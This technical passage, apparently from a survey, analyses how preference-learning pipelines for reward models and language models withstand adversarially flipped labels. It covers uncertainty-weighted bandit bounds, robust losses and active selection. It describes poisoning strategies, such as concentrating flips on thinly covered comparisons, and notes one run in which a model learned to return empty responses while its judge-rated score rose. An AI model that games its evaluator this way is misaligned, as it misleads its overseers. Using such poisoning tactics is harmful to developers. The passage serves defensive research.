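They fit a linear reward, so $\beta=1$ and there is no reference model. In every round the learner minimises

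$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad z_i=\theta^\top v_i,$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss. The weight of comparison $i$ is

$$w_i=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{v_i^\top S_i^{-1}v_i}}\right\},\qquad S_i=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_{j<i}w_j\,v_jv_j^\top.$$

The square root is the width of the confidence ellipsoid along $v_i$, the quantity that Das and colleagues use to select queries. Here $\kappa$, the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed margins, replaces the slope at each comparison's own margin. A comparison with a width below the threshold $\alpha$ gets full weight, and one with a width of $2\alpha$ gets half weight.

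The formula uses neither the label nor the margin, so an adversary can't raise a false label's weight by making it look plausible, as they can with losses that discount surprising labels.

The weight limits the total damage from $K$ flips for four reasons:

1. Flipping label $i$ changes the gradient by $w_iv_i$.
2. The effect of several flips together is at most the sum of their separate effects. Measured with $S_t$, the matrix for the current round $t$, the effect of one flip is $w_i\sqrt{v_i^\top S_t^{-1}v_i}$.
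3. New comparisons can only add to $S$, so the width along $v_i$ is never larger later than it was when the learner chose the comparison.
4. The weight times the width at that time is at most $\alpha$, by the definition of $w_i$.

All $K$ flips together therefore add at most $\alpha K$ to the error, whichever comparisons the adversary picks. The error here is the distance between the fitted parameters and the true ones, with each direction scaled by its coverage:

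$$\sqrt{(\theta_t-\theta^*)^\top S_t\,(\theta_t-\theta^*)}.$$

Honest disagreement among annotators already contributes an error of order $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, ignoring logarithms. Di and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt d/(K\sqrt\kappa)$ so that $\alpha K=\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, and the adversary then increases the error by no more than a constant factor. Without weights, a single flip could add as much as $2/\sqrt\lambda$, and the total would grow in proportion to $K$.

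### What the regret bound guarantees

Bandit theory measures success by regret, the total reward that the learner gives up by choosing worse options than the best available. With the weights above, regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dK}{\kappa},$$

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels, and the second is the cost of the adversary. Each false label costs as much as a fixed number of bad rounds, however long learning continues.

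Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Their proof for the second term uses $d$ options, one of which is better than the rest. The first $K$ times the learner compares that option with another, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss. The learner must therefore compare most options about $K$ times each to find the best one, which takes on the order of $dK$ rounds.

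The factor $d$ makes the guarantee weak for large models. Regret can't exceed a constant times $T$, so the bound is informative only if $dK$ is well below $T$. For a last layer with 4,000 features, this requires fewer than one false label in 4,000, even before accounting for $\kappa$.

The factor $1/\kappa$ can be large too. If the parameters have length at most $B$ and the features at most 1, margins can reach $2B$, and $1/\kappa$ is about $e^{2B}$. The factor is 57 for $B=2$ and about 22,000 for $B=5$. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues estimates the slope at each comparison, which removes $\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term but not from the $K$ term. They explain that an adversary can save its flips for comparisons where the slope is smallest, which are those with the clearest preferences.

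### When the number of false labels is unknown

The formula for $\alpha$ requires $K$, which a developer rarely knows. Di and colleagues replace it with a tolerance $\bar K$. If the true number of flips is at most $\bar K$, the bound holds with $\bar K$ in place of $K$. If the adversary flips more, the only guarantee left is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than $T$.

Setting $\bar K=\sqrt T$ keeps the bound at $d\sqrt T/\kappa$, the same order as with no adversary. The tolerance is then about 100 false labels in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million, so the tolerated share falls from 1% to 0.1%. An adversary who controls a fixed 5% of the labels exceeds the tolerance once the total number of labels is above 400.

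A higher tolerance loosens the regret bound even when every annotator is honest. With 10,000 labels, raising $\bar K$ from 100 to 1,000 raises the bound from about $200d/\kappa$ to $1{,}100d/\kappa$. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that some such tradeoff is unavoidable for bandits with numerical rewards. An algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest data must suffer regret proportional to $T$ in some case where total corruption is of order $\sqrt T$. Other researchers have a general method for adapting to an unknown $K$, but Di and colleagues point out that it works only against weak adversaries, who commit to their corruption before seeing the learner's choice.

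### Simulated attacks

Di and colleagues tested their algorithm, RCDB, on simulated problems with five features and 32 options. They ran 2,000 rounds with 45 false labels (the square root of 2,000, rounded up) and averaged the regret over ten runs. They used four attacks:

- **Greedy:** the adversary flips the first 45 labels.
- **Random:** the adversary flips each label with a fixed probability until it has used up its budget.
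- **Adversarial:** the adversary flips only labels that agree with the true preference, so it wastes no flips on honest mistakes.
- **Misleading:** the adversary picks a poor option and makes it win every comparison until the budget runs out.

RCDB had the lowest regret under all four attacks. The adversarial attack, which gives the learner only wrong labels at the start, raised regret the most. CoLSTIM, a method that adds random exploration, came closest to RCDB under the greedy and random attacks but was the most vulnerable to the misleading attack.

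The comparison with another baseline, MaxPairUCB, is the most useful because it selects pairs by the same rule as RCDB but gives them all full weight. MaxPairUCB had higher regret, which shows that RCDB's weights helped. Di and colleagues also tuned the baselines separately for each attack, but set RCDB's threshold from the number of false labels alone.

In a further test, they increased the greedy attack from 20 to 200 flips, or from 1% to 10% of all labels. Regret rose roughly in a straight line, as the theory predicts, and remained lowest for RCDB. These simulations suited the method, since the reward was linear, there were few features and RCDB knew $K$.

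### Discounting what the selector asked for

The comparison that the widest-ellipsoid rule selects also has the lowest weight. RCDB similarly adds a bonus for width when it picks a pair, then discounts the label if the width exceeds $\alpha$.

A discounted comparison still adds information, so discounting wide comparisons doesn't defeat the purpose of selecting them. At full weight, a comparison of width $q$ multiplies the determinant of $S$ by $1+\kappa q^2$. At the reduced weight $\alpha/q$, it multiplies the determinant by $1+\kappa\alpha q$. With $\kappa=\tfrac14$ and $\alpha=0.28$, a comparison of width 1 increases the determinant by 7% instead of 25%, while one of width 0.28, which keeps its full weight, increases it by only 2%. The widest comparison remains the most informative, so weighting doesn't change which comparison a D-optimal selector would choose next.

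The weight recovers as labels accumulate. For two directions with unit-length near-ties, $\lambda=1$, $\kappa=\tfrac14$ and a tolerance of $K=10$, $\alpha$ is 0.28. The first label in a direction gets a weight of 0.28 and the fifth gets 0.32. Labels count in full only after about 72 others in the same direction. Without discounting, 46 labels would give the same coverage. In a single direction, discounting provably at most doubles the number of labels needed to reach that coverage.

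The disadvantage is greater for a developer who stops early. Five labels in a sparse direction count as only 1.5, which cancels most of the saving that selection was meant to bring. The next table shows how far flipping one label moves a near-tie's parameter in the 95-and-5 dataset.

| Method | Shift with 95 labels | Shift with 5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or weights | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Penalty $\lambda=1$ | 0.04 | 0.44 |
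| Penalty and weights, earliest label | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Penalty and weights, latest label | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The weights roughly halve the shift in the sparse direction, but they also halve how much the model can learn from honest labels there. With the penalty alone, the parameter is 56% of its unpenalised value, and adding the weights reduces this to 27%.

Within a single direction, giving every comparison a weight $w$ has the same effect as raising the penalty from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/w$. Uncertainty weighting therefore acts like a penalty that is strong where labels are scarce and weakens as they accumulate. It matches the limit to the leverage more precisely than a fixed penalty does, but neither method can distinguish a false label from an honest one in the same place.

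Under RCDB, an early label keeps its low weight even if the selector later covers its direction well. A developer could recalculate all the weights once the dataset is complete. But in a live loop, later queries depend on earlier labels, so the recalculated weights would also depend on those labels, whereas the proof relies on each weight being fixed before its label arrives.

The scaling of the error also matters. In the example, ten flips can add as much as $\alpha K=2.8$ to the scaled error, which allows a parameter error of 0.7 in the direction with 95 labels and 2.4 in the direction with five. Five labels couldn't cause an error that large here, but the guarantee permits large errors where coverage is poor. Unlike a bandit learner, a developer who has spent the labelling budget can't go back and collect more labels in those directions.

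### Where the weight came from

Researchers developed uncertainty weighting for bandits with numerical rewards, such as recommendation systems that malicious users try to manipulate. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, recount how an attacker could make a standard algorithm take any chosen action in almost every round, with a total corruption that grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

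Zhao and colleagues responded by enlarging the confidence ellipsoid to allow for false rewards. If the total corruption $K$ is known, this multiplies the regret by $K$, giving $dK\sqrt T$. When $K$ is unknown, their algorithm keeps several ellipsoids for different levels of corruption and picks one at random in each round, and the regret is of order $dK^2\sqrt T$. That bound is useful only while $K$ is well below $T^{1/4}$, which is 10 for 10,000 rounds.

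He et al. then introduced the weight that Di et al. later adapted to preferences. This weight reduced the regret to $d\sqrt T+dK$, so the corruption $K$ now adds to the $d\sqrt T$ term instead of multiplying it.

They also describe an earlier alternative that changes the selection and needs no weights. If the same options are available in every round, a learner can query them according to an optimal design. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem then guarantees that no width exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$ after $n$ labels in ordinary regression. Together, $K$ flips add at most $K\sqrt{d/n}$ to the scaled error. This bound falls to $\sqrt d$, about the level of honest noise, once $n$ reaches $K^2$, which means about 100 balanced labels for 10 false ones and 10,000 for 100.

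The number of comparisons that RCDB discounts is also at most of order $K^2$, ignoring logarithms. For their problem, He and colleagues rejected optimal design because the options change from round to round. A developer who selects from a fixed pool doesn't have that difficulty, and can repeat a comparison by sending it to several annotators.

In *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023) extended the weight to nonlinear rewards. They measure a new point's uncertainty by how much two functions can differ there while nearly agreeing on the earlier data. In the regret bound, the eluder dimension replaces the number of features. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of points in which each is still uncertain given those before it.

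The eluder dimension is proportional to the number of features for generalised linear models and to the square of that number for quadratic functions. With 4,000 features, the dimension for quadratic functions is on the order of 16 million, and the adversary's term in the bound grows in proportion to it. The extension therefore helps little in practice with a flexible model unless the model's eluder dimension is small.

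### Recent work on delays and noise

Annotators often return labels after the selector has chosen more queries. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) studies this problem together with deliberate flips. Oh notes that delays leave the learner with less data, so each label that has arrived has more leverage. Active selection also gives each label more leverage when a developer uses it to buy fewer labels.

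Oh's algorithm calculates each width from all the pairs chosen so far, including those whose labels are still missing. This fixes the weight when the learner sends the query, so an adversary can't change it by delaying labels. The regret bound is of order $d(\sqrt T+K+D)$, where $D$ is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls them.

In simulations with 25 flips and an average delay of 100 rounds, this algorithm had lower regret than RCDB. It also covered cases where the learner sees some of the features only after choosing. The adversary's false labels arrived immediately while honest ones could be delayed, which made the problem harder.

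Oh warns that such methods could filter out legitimate minority views. A weight that doesn't depend on the label is the same for either answer to a comparison, so it doesn't single out minority answers. But it discounts everyone's answers about subjects that few comparisons cover, and a minority group may care most about those subjects.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) adds heavy-tailed noise, so even uncorrupted rewards are occasionally extreme. This matters less for comparisons, because a binary label is off by at most one.

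### Finished datasets

Theory for finished datasets focuses more on how the developer uses the fitted reward. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* reduces both DPO and training with a separate reward model to logistic regression. For the second approach, it analyses a pessimistic rule that scores each candidate policy using the reward parameters in the confidence set that are worst for it. A policy that relies on a poorly covered direction then scores badly unless even its worst case there is good.

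The reward lost compared with a chosen target policy is at most twice the parameter error, in coverage-scaled units, times

$$\sqrt{u^\top(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u}.$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the average $vv^\top$ in the data, and $u$ is the average feature difference between the target's responses and the reference model's. If $u$ is a unit vector in the second direction and we ignore $\lambda$, this factor is 4.5 for the 95-and-5 dataset and 1.4 for an even split. Balanced selection therefore reduces the possible harm from corrupted labels without reducing any label's weight.

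The same paper improves Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the reward DPO loses under random label flips, from a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons to $n^{-1/2}$. It also argues that the bounds in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), which reduces the problem to offline reinforcement learning, are either too loose or rely on proofs with gaps.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives each comparison its own error term $\delta_i$, so that the probability of the reported label becomes

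$$\sigma(r_w-r_l+\delta_i),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two responses. It assumes that $\delta_i$ is zero for most comparisons. Suppose the developer encourages this with a penalty $\tau\lvert\delta_i\rvert$, the usual choice for sparse errors. Minimising over $\delta_i$ then caps the label's push at $\tau$, as in the Huberised loss. The cap takes no account of coverage, so it doesn't stop the reward model from fitting an isolated false label.

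### Regret and the final model

RCDB chooses pairs that are likely to contain good responses, because every poor choice adds to its regret. It can therefore have low regret even if its estimates are poor for responses it rarely chooses. A developer collecting training data needs the finished model to perform well on prompts it hasn't seen, and the choices made during labelling don't matter in themselves. RCDB also can't choose its prompts, whereas many active selectors do.

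Applying RCDB to a language model raises further problems. RCDB assumes a procedure that can search all possible pairs of responses for the best one, and it refits the reward after every label. Its guarantee requires fixed features and a reward linear in them, and Di and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. If training changes the features, the widths change too, and a comparison that looked well covered when the learner chose it may later have high leverage while keeping its full weight.

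## What has been tested while the model chooses its own comparisons?

Most of the bounds so far assume a fixed set of comparisons, but when the model chooses its own comparisons, a false label also changes which ones annotators see next.

### A false label that changes the next question

Suppose a developer uses $\beta=1$ and no penalty, and queries the comparison with the smallest absolute margin. Comparisons A and B have perpendicular feature differences, so in a fixed dataset a label on A has no influence on B. In the first round, four of five annotators choose the better response on A, but through bad luck only two of six do on B. The developer then buys ten more honest labels for whichever comparison has the smaller absolute margin. Eight of them favour the better response if the comparison is A, and seven do if it is B. The table shows the margins in favour of the better response.

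| First-round labels | A, round one | B, round one | Next ten labels go to | A, final | B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1.39 | −0.69 | B | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| One label on A reversed | 0.41 | −0.69 | A | 1.01 | −0.69 |

The extra labels repair most of the damage on A. But the model ends up with the wrong preference on B, where nobody lied, because the labels that would have corrected it went to A.

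A penalty $\lambda$ doesn't remove this problem. In a fixed dataset, it limits the effect of one flip to $\beta\lVert v\rVert/\lambda$. If the flip also leads the algorithm to replace $m$ later comparisons, each replacement removes one push and adds another, so the limit becomes

$$\frac{(1+2m)\,\beta\lVert v\rVert}{\lambda}.$$

With ten replacements, this is 21 times the original limit. The regret bound of Di and colleagues does not have this problem because its proof holds even when later queries depend on earlier labels.

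Another solution is to collect labels twice. One of Zhao and Jun's algorithms uses its early labels only to choose which comparisons to query. It then collects fresh labels for the same comparisons and fits the final model to those alone, because their confidence bound requires comparisons chosen independently of the labels in the fit. A false label in the final batch can't change the queries, so the fixed-dataset bounds apply to it. But a false label in an earlier round can still leave some direction with few comparisons. The procedure also roughly doubles the number of labels needed, and the practical version Zhao and Jun tested fits the model to all the labels instead.

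### The first loops with noisy annotators

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is an early example of combining active selection with a noise-aware loss. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward models to the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

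They also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the comparison. The probability of the reported label is then

$$0.9\,\sigma(z)+0.05.$$

This is the formula that flipping-aware DPO later used, with a constant flip rate of 5%. At a margin of −4, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.24, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary logistic loss, so wrong labels on clear comparisons have much less influence. On near-ties, the formula has the same drawback as flipping-aware DPO, because without a penalty, flipping one of many labels moves the parameters about 11% farther than under the ordinary loss.

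Christiano and colleagues found that their selection rule performed worse than random queries on some tasks. The simulated annotator in these experiments made no errors, and they did not test the loss without the 10% assumption, so we can't determine from the results whether the loss made selection safer.

They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, because the behaviour it had to evaluate changed as training went on. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score. Results from a fixed dataset may therefore not apply when comparisons are collected throughout training, even if no labels are false.

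*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with simulated annotators that err in different ways. One follows the Bradley-Terry model and errs mostly on close comparisons. Another reverses 10% of its answers at random, which creates labels that no reward function can explain (*Residual Reward Models*, 2025). Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, and both often performed poorly with these two annotators.

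They also compared six selection rules on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. Rules based on the model's uncertainty gave the best results, while rules that spread queries across different behaviours did no better than random selection. But those coverage rules measured the distance between the robot's recorded states, so the result is only weak evidence about D-optimal design, which measures coverage in the model's features.

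One of the simulated annotators could declare a tie. The uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules did, but still produced better robots. In the logistic loss, a tie counts as half a label for each response, so it adds as much curvature as an ordinary label and pulls the margin towards zero. Replacing an honest tie with a false preference changes the gradient by $\tfrac12\beta v$, half as much as flipping a preference does. Allowing ties should therefore reduce the leverage of false labels on near-ties, though Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

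They tested label smoothing separately, on the two-legged Walker robot with 500 queries and 10% of labels reversed, and found only a small gain. They cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues for the method, but that paper describes adjusting the predicted probability, while they smoothed the label. With a smoothed label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is still 0.93 in magnitude at a margin of −4.

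Later researchers mostly settled on one selection rule. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), for example, varies only the annotators and always uses disagreement between reward models, because that rule had most reliably produced the best results.

### Robust losses inside a loop

The most useful comparison of robust losses in a loop comes from Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*. All the methods selected queries by disagreement, and the simulated annotator reversed 30% of its answers at random. The starting point was PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from compared clips. Cheng and colleagues added one of four robust methods to it:

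- **Label smoothing**, equivalent to cDPO at $\varepsilon=0.05$.
- **Mean absolute error**, which for two options is the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues applied to language models.
- **Truncated cross-entropy**, which keeps the first four terms of a series for the logistic loss and is also redescending.
- **Loss-based trimming**, which drops the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of them.

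The paper's own method, RIME, ignores labels whose loss exceeds a moving threshold and reverses labels that the model gives a probability below 0.1%. It also trains the reward model before any labels arrive, using a score for unfamiliar behaviour, to give the filter a better starting point.

| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
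| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Loss-based trimming | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The return is the total reward the robot collects in an episode. Label smoothing barely helped, as expected, since it weakens true and false labels by the same factor. The redescending losses improved on PEBBLE in every task, so discounting surprising labels can work while the model chooses its own comparisons, when labels are flipped at random. But results varied widely between runs. RIME's success rate on Hammer, for example, had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

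Discounting also depended on the reward model's early training. On Walker, with 500 labels and a 10% error rate, the full RIME method scored 909. Without the early training, RIME's filter scored 688, below the 749 of PEBBLE, which has no filter. With few labels and an untrained reward model, the filter probably removed too many correct labels.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how errors change the number of labels needed:

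| Task | 20% errors | 30% errors | 30% errors, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press | 92% | 39% | 80% |

Doubling the number of labels didn't fully make up for the extra errors on any of the three tasks. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ from the theory of random flips implies that 2.25 times as many labels would be needed. Errors can therefore quickly cancel out the labels saved by active selection.

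Real annotators can make errors this often. Five students with no robotics background compared clips of a one-legged robot learning backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

### When the errors fall on near-ties

Random flips are the easiest case for RIME's filter. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* follows its experimental setup but also reverses the labels on which the reward model is least certain. These are RIME's average returns over five runs:

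| Task | Flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | Near-ties | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Quadruped | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| | Near-ties | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |
| Walker | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| | Near-ties | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, flips on near-ties did more damage than random flips at every rate, and at 40% the robot learned almost nothing. On Walker, flips on near-ties usually did less damage than random flips. The differences on Walker and Quadruped are often small compared with the variation between runs.

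Both outcomes are plausible because some of the model's near-ties are true ties, where a false label does little harm, and others are comparisons the model has not learned about yet.

Errors on true near-ties can do much less harm than random errors. In one test, a small vision-language model acted as the annotator, comparing images of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly when the images were similar. Training on its labels gave a return of −201, whereas training on labels with random errors at the same rate gave −2,237.

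RIME also lost much of its advantage when errors depended on the content of the clips. Across error patterns and rates, it did not come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, even though the competing algorithms had no filter for false labels. SURF, which creates extra training labels from its own reward model, often did worst, possibly because it copied the annotator's errors.

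Some newer robust methods have been tested without letting the model choose its comparisons. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) tested label error rates of up to 40% on fixed datasets. They did not compare their method with RIME because RIME relies on new queries during training and is hard to adapt to a fixed dataset.

### How much selection helps language models

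Oh and colleagues tested active selection in online DPO, where the current model writes the responses and a judge labels them during training. They used four models and 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. They tried 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, with three random seeds each. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations.

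With GPT-5 as the judge, a seven-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection.

Oh and colleagues added no false labels, but some of their judges were poor. In one run, a two-billion-parameter model learned to return empty responses to all 16 test prompts, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. Active selection sometimes prevented this kind of collapse. With the same model and judge, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection and barely changed under active selection. But with another model, judge and dataset, active selection lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1. Most of these averages reflect a collapse in only some of the runs.

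The active rule chose comparisons with large margins, so these results don't show whether querying near-ties works. Combining results from different papers also requires checking which rule each paper used. *CoAct* (2026) credits Muldrew and colleagues with a rule that selects the least certain preferences, while Oh and colleagues credit them with one that selects the largest margins.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports more favourable results for active selection. Two of its rules for choosing response pairs consistently beat earlier heuristics and standard dueling-bandit methods, both for training reward models and for fine-tuning language models.

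Zhao and Jun also found a benefit, in a simpler setting. They froze a two-billion-parameter language model and trained only a linear reward on top of it, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. This setup is close to the log-linear case in the theory. They compared their rule with random selection and four active rules, querying 50 comparisons at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Their rule gave the most accurate reward model. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while the smallest-margin rule started slowly and caught up.

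Each reward model then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the picks made with the paper's rule higher on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a test on artificial data, Zhao and Jun made 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones, with the hard ones mostly varying along one shared direction. The smallest-margin rule used its labels on the hard comparisons and left other directions thinly covered. Even after 20,000 labels, it left many easy preferences uncertain and did much worse than the other rules. The test had no false labels, but the rule's choices would have given a single false label high leverage in the thinly covered directions.

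### What a small gain is worth

Suppose an adversary controls 100 of 10,000 randomly selected labels, and would still control 100 if the total were smaller. If active selection gives an equally good model with 9,000 labels, the share of false labels rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, and the average effect of flipping one label rises by about 11%. If it needs only 1,000 labels, the share is 10% and the average effect is ten times as large. A small gain in efficiency justifies only a small cut in the number of labels, which adds little exposure to the adversary. The danger is that a developer cuts the number much further because theory predicts a large saving.

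A selector can also increase exposure by concentrating labels in a few directions, without reducing the number of labels needed. If it doesn't improve the model either, the developer takes on that risk for no benefit. Oh and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen with large-margin selection, although they didn't measure coverage.

By the same reasoning, a developer who keeps all 10,000 labels could justify using a D-optimal selector because it lowers the worst-case effect of flipping a label, even if the trained model is no better on honest labels.

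### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the loss, the selection rule and the type of flip together. The main studies each vary one or two of the three:

| Study | Losses or filters | Selection rules | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Ordinary loss; smoothing in a separate test | Six | Several kinds of simulated error |
| Cheng and colleagues | Six methods | Disagreement only | Random flips in the loss comparison |
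| *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* | RIME and three methods without a filter | Not compared | Random, near-tie and adversarial flips, among others |
| Oh and colleagues | DPO only | Random and large-margin | None added |
| Zhao and Jun | Logistic loss only | Random and several active rules | None added |

Di and colleagues' bandit simulations come closest to testing uncertainty weighting while the model chooses its own comparisons. They compare weighted and unweighted learning when labels are deliberately flipped, but they don't include the other robust losses.

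Several conclusions about active selection therefore rest on fixed datasets. Experiments in which the model chose its own comparisons support the findings that label smoothing does little against random flips and that redescending losses can help. The finding that redescending losses fail on isolated labels comes from calculations with fixed comparisons. Datasets that were complete before the attack provide the evidence that rDPO and Dr. DPO can amplify flips chosen by an attacker, that a penalty limits the damage, and that trimming can remove informative comparisons.

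A loop could change these results in either direction. Later queries can bring honest labels that correct a false one, as happened with comparison A. A false label can also divert queries that another comparison needed, as happened with comparison B.
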